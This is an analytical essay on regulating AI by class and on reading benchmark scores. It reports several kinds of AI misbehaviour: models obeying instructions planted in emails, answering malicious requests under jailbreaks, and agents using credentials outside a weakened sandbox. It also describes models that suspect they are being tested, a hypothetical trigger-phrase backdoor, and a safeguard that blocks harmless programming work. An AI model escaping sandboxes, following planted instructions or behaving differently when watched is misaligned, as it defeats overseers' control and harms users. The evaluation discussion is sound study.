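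The spread also affects how many clean trials a product should need before the restriction is lifted. If the spread is 3 points, about 140 clean trials make it 95% probable that the product's failure rate is below 3%. If the spread is 1 point, reaching the same probability takes about 600. The rule for clean trials that uses no group data requires 99. A bad group record therefore justifies asking for more evidence from a product, but a good product can still provide it.

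A provisional restriction based on a group average is reasonable if:

- there is little or no test data for the system itself
- the regulator chose the group before seeing its average, and the members share features that affect how often they fail
- the average is worse than the standard, and the spread is small enough that most members would fail it
- the likely harm from using the system is greater than the harm from whatever people will use in the meantime
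- the restriction covers only the risky uses and has a review date
- the maker has a practical way to get the system tested

The regulator should lift it when:

- somebody independent of the maker has tested the exact version, with the settings, data and human checks that it will have in use
- there are enough trials to outweigh the group average, given the spread
- the results include each type of error, with confidence intervals, for every group of people the system could seriously harm
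- the system meets the standard that the regulator set beforehand
- the regulator has seen the full results (the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains that nobody had told Britain's data protection regulator about the bias in the police software until the week before)

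## Restricting a whole class of models

A class rule restricts or exempts every system that shares some feature, such as the amount of computing used to train it or the country where its developer is based. Class rules take little work to apply because a regulator does not need to test any of the systems, and they can take effect before there is a finished model to test. They are also predictable, because a company can usually tell in advance whether its product will fall into the class.

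The drawback is that a class rule catches some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI models, 100 of them dangerous, and the regulator restricts the 200 largest:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the class** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Outside it** | 20 | 780 | 800 |

The rule stops 80 dangerous models, but most of the models it restricts are harmless, and a fifth of the dangerous ones escape it.

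The regulator can do better by using the class only to choose which models to test. Suppose its test flags 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If it tests the 200 models in the class and restricts those the test flags, it restricts 76 dangerous models and 12 harmless ones. Testing all 1,000 would restrict 19 more dangerous models, but would take 800 more tests and restrict 78 more harmless models. Testing them all is probably worthwhile if a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but probably not if it would only give bad restaurant advice.

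Training compute suits this role because developers can measure it easily and forecast it early, although Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk".

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. By this estimate, a model with 110 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. With 115 billion parameters, it would have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and been presumed to pose systemic risk, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

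Developers can still sell models in this class, but they have extra duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Meeting these duties takes time and money, even if the model is harmless. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold in mid-2025.

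The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate the computing in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

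The burden of proof is on the developer. Under *Article 52* of the Act, the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model then stays in the class. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines require the developer to base its case on the model's capabilities, so good safeguards alone probably won't be enough. This is awkward for a developer that notifies early, since it has to describe the capabilities of a model it hasn't finished training.

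To cover dangerous models outside the class, the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission then has to make the argument for including it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a developer whose model is in the class because of its training compute.

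Outsiders can't easily judge how well the rebuttal works in practice. The Commission has to publish a list of the models in the class, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. A developer considering a challenge may therefore have no earlier decisions to learn from. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

### A class that keeps growing

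In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Commission's Code of Practice warned that the class was becoming too large. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The compute threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

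The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A year after the warning, the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026.

Raising the threshold would restrict fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. Suppose the regulator in the first example restricts only the 50 largest models, of which 40 are dangerous. It then restricts 10 harmless models instead of 120, but misses 60 dangerous models instead of 20.

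The chairs reply that the Act covers risks specific to the most advanced models, so a model that has fallen behind should leave the class. That is a fair reading of the Act, but a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Better training methods also allow smaller models to match older, larger ones. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations by using 1.25 × 10²⁴. A fixed threshold would miss that model, and raising the threshold would widen the gap.

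A quick way to contest the presumption is therefore the better of these remedies, since it can exempt harmless models without also exempting the dangerous ones. But it needs staff. If 300 developers each filed a challenge that took one expert two months, the Commission would need 50 experts for a year. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, so the challenges would occupy half the unit full-time for that year.

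### High-risk uses and their exceptions

The AI Act restricts classes of systems by their purpose, listing uses such as hiring and granting credit as high-risk. Purpose is usually a better guide to harm than size, because a small program that rejects job applicants can do more damage than a large one that writes poems.

Article 6 of the Act lets some systems on the list out. A system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things:

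- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human review
- prepares material for somebody else's assessment

The exception depends on a system's role in a decision, so a good test record isn't enough to qualify for it. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A program that converts CVs to a standard format can leave the class, but one that profiles and ranks applicants stays in it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than any human recruiter.

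Developers also decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request, and an authority can overrule them. This is much quicker than persuading the Commission, but it relies on inspections to catch mistakes. If 1,000 developers exempt their systems and 50 of them are wrong, inspectors who check 100 at random will find about five of the mistakes.

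### The DeepSeek evaluation

Country of origin is a cruder way to define a class of models than size or purpose. The strongest test results that politicians have cited for restricting Chinese models come from an evaluation of one company's models, those of DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released the evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results, and *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives further figures.

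| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak** | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| **Tried to pass on login codes after an attacker planted instructions** | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| **Solved hacking challenges (Cybench)** | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| **Repeated misleading Chinese government narratives when asked in Chinese** | 12% (V3.1) | 2% to 3% |

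(A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training.)

The login codes come from a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance.

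CAISI tested three models from one company, DeepSeek, which can't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick nevertheless said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A consultant quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) similarly generalized to Chinese models as a whole. Representative Darin LaHood drew a narrower conclusion, hoping the findings would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. CAISI was more careful than any of them. MeriTalk reported that it described the results as preliminary and acknowledged known limitations in its measurements.

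### Criticisms of the evaluation

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford develops models without safety restrictions, so has an interest in the matter, but makes one very good point. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their data to servers in China, while people who download the weights can run them without sending data anywhere. The evaluation's warnings about national security don't distinguish between these cases. CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so its hijacking results are evidence about the models, not about what happens to data on DeepSeek's servers.

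Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which might be just as easy to jailbreak. This is only partly right, since gpt-oss is an open model too, but one model is little evidence for deciding whether the weakness comes from being Chinese or from being open. The American models also differed from one another. According to figures CAISI published later, gpt-oss solved 43% of the tasks on a software repair benchmark, V3.1 solved 55% and Opus 4 solved 67%, so a buyer who chose gpt-oss because it was American would have got the weakest of the three on that benchmark.

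Critics also object to the private benchmarks because outsiders can't reproduce the results. This is a real drawback, but developers can train their models on public tests or report only the tests on which their models do well. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, it reported results level with those of American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), which chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, found the model about eight months behind.

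### Later tests of Chinese models

Several of the 2025 findings don't hold for later Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides the clearest contrast. It found that this model, from another Chinese company, resisted all the public hijacking attacks the testers tried.

| Finding on DeepSeek's models in 2025 | Finding on a later Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Easy to hijack | No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. It also resisted custom attacks longer than other open models, though not as long as closed American ones. |
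| Easy to jailbreak | GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. |
| More expensive than a similar American model | DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. |
| Repeated government narratives | Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. |

GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The hijacking result would matter most to a buyer who wants an agent to read email, but a regulator worried about weapons would care more about the biology answers.

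Hacking ability also varies widely. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American study in July 2026 gave Kimi K3, a newer model from the maker of Kimi K2 Thinking, an overall score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Two months later, an American developer reported that the newest model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release generally. An average over the two Chinese models would overstate Kimi K3's ability and understate that of Z.ai's model.

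### The American ban on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public a ban on DeepSeek in civilian federal agencies. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Woollacott (2026) explains in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and buy no more of them. The ban also covers contractors and any technology built using DeepSeek's models. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that it does not apply to private use.

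The department's main reason is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad legal powers to access them. It also fears that the models could contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

The ban is a poor fit for its main reason. It covers copies that an agency runs on its own computers, even though those copies send nothing to China. It also names only DeepSeek, although Chinese law applies equally to services that Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai run in China. A rule against sending government data to any server under Chinese jurisdiction would fit much better and also apply to an American company that stored data there.

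The fear of hidden faults is a better reason to include downloaded copies. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a request, and then, for example, to write insecure code. If the phrase appeared in one of every billion ordinary requests, a million random test requests would have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Good test results are therefore weak evidence against this danger, and a regulator has to consider who made the model and who could put pressure on them. Hartford stresses that the 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of such a backdoor. That is a reason not to accuse DeepSeek of planting one, but an agency that handles secrets can still reasonably avoid the risk.

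A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes a broader case against Chinese models. Its main precedent is Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural phone networks despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warn that some licences now require large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

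These are reasons for a company to know which models it uses and to be able to switch. They are weaker when the model is a downloaded copy, which keeps working even if the developer stops offering new versions.

The committees also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on government use would not have prevented this, because criminals could still download the model. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, notes that American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of "distilling" their models, or training on their outputs. If the accusations are true, distillation may justify penalties against the companies responsible, but it doesn't make their models less reliable.

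Each reason supports a different restriction:

| Reason | What it applies to | Restriction it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign government can demand the data** | Every service under that country's jurisdiction | No sensitive data on such services |
| **Possible hidden backdoor** | Every model from a developer open to pressure | No use in the most sensitive systems |
| **Developer could cut off access** | Every product that depends on it | A tested replacement for essential services |
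| **Poor resistance to hijacking** | The version tested | No use as an agent with untrusted material, until a version passes |
| **Users can remove the safeguards** | Every downloadable model, including American ones | Tests of dangerous abilities before release |

South Korea used a narrower restriction in 2025. In February, its privacy regulator had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended over the handling of personal data. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed its practices. A restriction like this can end once the company corrects the fault, which isn't possible when the restriction is based on the company being Chinese.

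### Acting on statistics alone

Philosophers and lawyers have long debated whether it is wrong to act against somebody purely because of statistics about their group. In a standard example, a bus injures a pedestrian at night and nobody sees which company it belongs to. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet most people think the company shouldn't have to pay on this evidence. If the only evidence were an eyewitness whose testimony made it 80% likely that the bus was blue, most would think the company should have to pay.

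The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave another example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, knowing nothing else about them. There is a 50.1% chance that this person didn't pay, so if statistics were enough, the organisers would win. They could sue every other spectator in the same way and collect from all thousand, including the 499 who paid.

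Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the bus was blue, its colour helped cause the witness to report a blue bus, whereas the accident didn't cause the company's 80% share of the buses.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have reported another colour, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80% of the buses.

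Enoch and his co-authors care about this property mainly because of its effect on behaviour, and don't think courts should value it for its own sake. If a court will hold spectators liable because of the attendance figures, a person at the gate gains nothing by buying a ticket. The court would be punishing people for what others did and giving them less reason to obey the law.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer is more sympathetic to statistics, and argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual evidence depends on generalisations too. A court believes a witness partly because people who see something clearly are usually right about it. His argument weakens the idea that statistics are a wholly different kind of evidence, but it doesn't remove the problem about incentives.

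### Products and people

CAISI's hijacking test meets both Thomson's standard and that of Enoch and his co-authors. R1-0528 followed the planted instructions because it was vulnerable to hijacking, and a more resistant model would have done better. A developer's nationality meets neither standard as evidence of that vulnerability, because DeepSeek would be Chinese however well its models resisted attack.

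But much of the discomfort in the court cases comes from blaming a person, and a restriction on a product needn't blame anybody. When a car maker recalls a batch of cars because one in a hundred may have a faulty airbag, nobody thinks the recall wrongs the sound cars. An AI model has no right to individual treatment either, so a regulator may restrict it on weaker evidence than a court would need against a person. When a model has few test results, a regulator using partial pooling must even give weight to the group.

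When a regulator restricts a product, the developer can lose its investment, and users can lose a cheap tool that works well for them. They have a reasonable claim to know why the regulator restricted it and to have a chance to show that the reason doesn't apply. The claim is stronger when the class is defined by the developer's nationality, since the developer can't change that and people may take the rule as a judgement on everyone from that country. It is weaker when the restriction is light, such as a requirement to assess the risks of a very large model, which is a small burden compared with a ban.

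The argument about incentives also applies to products almost unchanged. Suppose a Chinese developer could make its agent resistant to hijacking for $2 million, and could then earn $5 million from government customers if it were allowed to sell to them. If passing a test lifts the restriction, the developer makes a $3 million profit. If the government permanently bans every Chinese model, the developer loses the $2 million unless private customers will pay for the improvement. A compute threshold has a related weakness, because a developer can avoid it by training a slightly smaller model that is no safer.

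Letting a model leave the restricted class therefore spares harmless products and gives developers a reason to make dangerous ones safer. This works only if a test can detect the danger. CAISI's test can detect poor resistance to hijacking. No test can yet detect a backdoor in a model that would handle military secrets, so a promise to lift the ban after a clean result would reward a developer who had hidden a backdoor well.

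## Reading rankings and benchmark scores

A hospital that has to buy one of ten AI scan readers can use a ranking, because it only needs to know which product is best. But a rank doesn't show whether a product is good enough. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 1%. If the ten products have error rates between 0.2% and 0.8%, even the lowest-ranked is acceptable. If their error rates are between 3% and 9%, the hospital should reject all ten.

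A rule based on ranks alone ignores how safe the products are. A regulator that withdraws the worst of ten products every year will withdraw one even if all ten are safe, and keep nine even if all ten are dangerous. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related danger in European law. Machine learning researchers mostly test models to compare them, while the AI Act's accuracy requirement is about whether a system suits a particular use. Developers could try to meet that requirement with comparisons that don't show whether their system suits its use.

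Ranks have one advantage over raw scores. An unusually hard laboratory test raises every product's failure rate, so none of the rates predicts how often the product will fail in a hospital. But the product that ranks best on the test may still be the best one in the hospital.

### Ten identical models

Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of exactly 4%, and a laboratory tests each on 500 independent tasks. A model fails 20 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. The best and worst of ten results typically lie about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so the best model will fail about 2.7% of its tasks and the worst about 5.3%. A report that the worst model failed twice as often as the best would be accurate, even though all ten have the same true failure rate.

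If the laboratory repeated the test with new tasks, the winner would have about a one in ten chance of winning again. Using 5,000 tasks would narrow the typical range to 3.6% to 4.4%, but some model would still come last. Adding models widens the range. With 42 identical models and 500 tasks each, scores would typically run from about 2.2% to 6%.

An ordinary significance test can make this worse. For two models chosen in advance, a gap of about 2.4 percentage points would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but the typical gap between the best and worst of these ten identical models is 2.6 points. Picking out the two extremes amounts to making all 45 possible comparisons, and after correcting for that, a gap must exceed about 3.9 points to be significant.

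When a table ranks ten equally good models, a buyer who chooses the first loses nothing, but a regulator who bans the last removes a product that is as safe as the rest.

### Hospital league tables

Governments faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began to publish league tables of schools and hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) studied exam results in English schools and deaths after heart surgery in New York, and argued that a published rank should come with its own confidence interval.

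To calculate an interval for each hospital's rank, a statistician draws a plausible true rate for every hospital from the range consistent with its data, ranks the hospitals by those rates, and repeats this thousands of times. If a hospital ranks between 3rd and 31st in the middle 95% of these rankings, its interval is 3rd to 31st. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found that many of the intervals covered a large part of the table. In the example with ten identical models, the interval for the first-place model would run from first to about seventh, and the interval for the fifth-place model would cover all ten positions.

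Hospitals treat different patients, so a hospital that takes the sickest people can have the highest death rate even if it has the best surgeons. Statisticians can adjust for age and illness, but only as far as the records describe them.

Many readers judge a table by checking whether two 95% intervals overlap. For two systems chosen in advance, this is too cautious, because intervals of equal width only separate once the gap is about 40% larger than a significant difference requires. Goldstein and Healy had suggested a remedy in 1995. If each bar extends 1.39 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96, two bars stop overlapping at about the point where the difference becomes significant. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.)

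Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard, which tests AI agents on repairing business software, is one of the few AI rankings that publish intervals:

| Agent and model | Average fixed | 95% interval | Fixed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 65.5% to 69.9% | 54.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.1% to 68.5% | 48.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, Opus 4.6 | 66.9% | 64.6% to 69.7% | 45.5% |
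| GitHub Copilot, Opus 4.7 | 65.9% | 64.4% to 67.5% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 64.4% to 67.1% | 45.5% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2 Codex | 60.8% | 59.2% to 62.0% | 49.5% |

The top five scores are all consistent with a true rate of 66.5%, so their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Codex is clearly behind them on average, but it ranks third of the six for bugs fixed in every run. It may therefore be a better choice than the model ranked second on average for a company that needs the same repair to work each time.

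The intervals also seem too narrow for a decision about other software. The percentages in the last column suggest that the test has about 100 bugs. If so, each score could change by roughly eight points in either direction on a different set of bugs, but the published margins are only one to three points. Those margins probably reflect how much the results vary when an agent tries the same bugs again.

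### Comparing models on the same tasks

If two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out when an evaluator compares them. Suppose model A fails 20 of 500 tasks and model B fails 30. B's failure rate is 2 percentage points higher, but if the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from B being 0.7 points better to B being 4.7 points worse, which is too wide to show which model is better.

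Suppose the evaluator checks the individual tasks and finds that both models failed the same 18. A failed two tasks that B completed, and B failed 12 that A completed. If the models were equally good, each of these 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would have a probability of only 1.3%, so A is very probably better on tasks of this kind.

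The same totals can also be much weaker evidence that the models differ. If the models shared only five failures, A would have failed 15 tasks alone and B 25, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 15% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to publish the results for each task, or at least the number of tasks on which the models disagreed, because readers can't work out either from the two totals.

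### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Developers also rank their own models against one another. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how its models behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

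The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a 92% reduction, which chance could not plausibly explain even if Anthropic had run only 100 scenarios on each model. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is only two scenarios in every thousand. Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small, so this gap is not a good reason for a customer to prefer Mythos 5.2.

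The comparison also doesn't show that 3.1% is acceptable. It looks low next to 39%, but the 39% is a reason to worry about Mythos 5. The number of incidents in deployment depends on how often agents come across a similar opportunity. If one task in 1,000 offers one, and the model takes it 3.1% of the time, a company running a million tasks a day would have about 31 incidents a day. That might be tolerable if the agents can only reach each other's temporary files, but not if they can reach patients' records.

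The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which an agent gets a routine task and something outside a weakened sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A bank that considers any unauthorised access a breach would need the rate at which models reached outside.

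Models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often with simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. A reduction of 96% would lower a rate of 20% to 0.8%. A regulator deciding about a particular product should look at the rate with the measures that product will have.

Two models with the same rate of misbehaviour can also pose different risks because, as O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out, a more capable model can take more serious actions once it is outside the sandbox. On a test of finding 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. This gap is far too large to be chance. Mythos 5.2 also said that it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so its 3.1% may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real work.

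### The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can take advantage of chance by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. If it tested ten identical versions on 500 tasks each, and every version had a true failure rate of 4%, it could typically report a rate near 2.7%. With 27 versions, it could report about 2.3%.

Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the operators of Chatbot Arena of making this possible. On this popular leaderboard, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the period before it released Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies received ratings 17 points apart, with four other models between them. (A lead of 17 points means winning about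 52% of votes.)

Singh and colleagues also objected that developers have unequal access to the votes and questions, which they can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI received about 20% of this data and Google 19%, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When they put more Arena data in a model's training mixture, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

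The operators replied that their rules on private testing were public, that any developer could submit several versions, and that they only listed scores for models the developer had released. They also said that the study's simulation wrongly treated all versions as equally good. This is a fair point, because a company that tries 27 versions and releases the best one may have made a better product. If the rating relies only on votes cast after the company chooses that version, luck in the private tests no longer raises it.

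Developers can still gain an advantage by learning what voters like, even when the votes are new. Voters may reward an answer for being friendly or well laid out, and neither makes a medical assistant safe. The listed version also has to be the one that people can use. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place in April 2025. When the leaderboard's operators added the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd.

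### Remembered answers

The text a model is trained on can include the solutions to a public test. Endor Labs, a security company, tested whether Fable 5 could write safe code in 200 tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. In almost all of these, the model reproduced a published correction it had memorised in training. No instruction in the prompt can prevent this.

Suppose a model completes 120 of 200 tasks, including 38 whose solutions it had memorized. Its score is 60%, but it completed only 82 of the other 162 tasks, or 51%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how it will do on new software, unless the memorized tasks were also unusually easy or hard. If another model scored 55% without having memorized any solutions, the ranking put the two models in the wrong order.

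A memorised answer can still matter in a test of dangerous abilities. A model that has memorised how to attack a particular program can help a criminal attack it, even if the model couldn't have worked out the method itself. The evaluator should report such answers separately instead of discarding them.

### The wrong mix of tasks

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks that somebody chose to include. Suppose one scan reader does very well on routine scans and badly on difficult ones, while another is more even:

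| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors on routine scans** | 1% | 3% |
| **Errors on difficult scans** | 10% | 5% |
| **Benchmark with 10% difficult scans** | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| **Specialist hospital with 50% difficult scans** | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Reader A scores higher on the benchmark, but the specialist hospital should buy Reader B. Their ranking reverses when difficult scans make up two-sevenths of the total, or about 29%.

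If products are tested on different mixes of tasks, one can score worse overall even though it is better at every type of task. Suppose Reader C errs on 1% of routine scans and 8% of difficult ones, while Reader D errs on 2% and 10%. C's maker tests it on 200 routine and 800 difficult scans, and it gets 6.6% wrong. D's maker tests it on 800 routine and 200 difficult scans, and it gets 3.6% wrong. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also make a hospital look worse than others because it treats the sickest patients.

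The operators of BridgeBench, a set of AI tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place in their ranking for avoiding made-up answers, and that its accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. They said somebody had "nerfed" the model, meaning deliberately weakened it. But the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. On the six tasks common to both tests, the results had barely changed.

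Changing what is measured can also reverse a ranking, even when the tasks stay the same. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives each model two scores on a set of programming tasks. The "tasteful" score includes an AI judge's verdict on code quality and some preferences about the code's design, both of which the basic score leaves out.

| | Basic score | Tasteful score |
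|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| **Fable 5** | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of these four on one measure and last on the other. A company that will maintain the code for ten years has good reason to care about the tasteful score, although that score also depends on the judge. Three weeks later, the benchmark began using a panel of AI models as judges, to reduce variation in the results, and running each model three times (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*).

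Overall scores have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide how much each part counts. Rabanser and colleagues give equal weight to an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with changed conditions and how well its confidence predicts its success, but they advise users to look at whichever matters most for their purpose. They also found that the leading developers' models had similar overall reliability, so a buyer may learn little about an agent's reliability from its developer's name.

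### Settings and safeguards

A developer tests a model together with software that gives it tools, passes on its instructions and limits how long it can work. In Microsoft's table, Opus 4.7 ranks first when run in Claude Code and fourth when run in GitHub Copilot. Each attempt takes about 493 seconds in Claude Code and 245 in GitHub Copilot. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 lost points because it often ran out of time, so a longer time limit might have improved its rank without any change to the model.

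Developers often leave out details of the prompts, tools and methods behind their benchmark scores. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) describes a week in September when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best published scores on programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that it was the best model for programming, because the companies had published very little about how they obtained the scores.

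Safeguards can change a rank even more. When BridgeMind, the company behind BridgeBench, retested Fable 5 in July 2026, after the model's suspension ended, the model fell from ninth place to 41st of 42. Anthropic had added a safeguard that passed some requests to an older model, and BridgeMind scored those requests as zero.

Mercor, which tests models on professional work, also retested Fable 5 that summer. The model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. It still came first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Mercor explains that the new safeguard flags more harmless programming requests than before and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results on other professional tasks were almost unchanged.

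Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks it attempts, a safeguard passes 30% of requests to an older model, and the older model completes 70% of those. There are three defensible scores:

- 77%, if the evaluator counts the older model's answers
- 80%, if the evaluator leaves out the requests that the safeguard passed on
- 56%, if those requests score zero

The 77% measures what a customer gets, so it is the right figure for most buyers. The 80% measures the new model's performance on the requests it handles, and the 56% is the share of tasks it completes itself. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs a separate test with the safeguards off. None of the three figures measures how often the model fails on safety, and BridgeMind's method can make a model look worse because its developer has made it more cautious.

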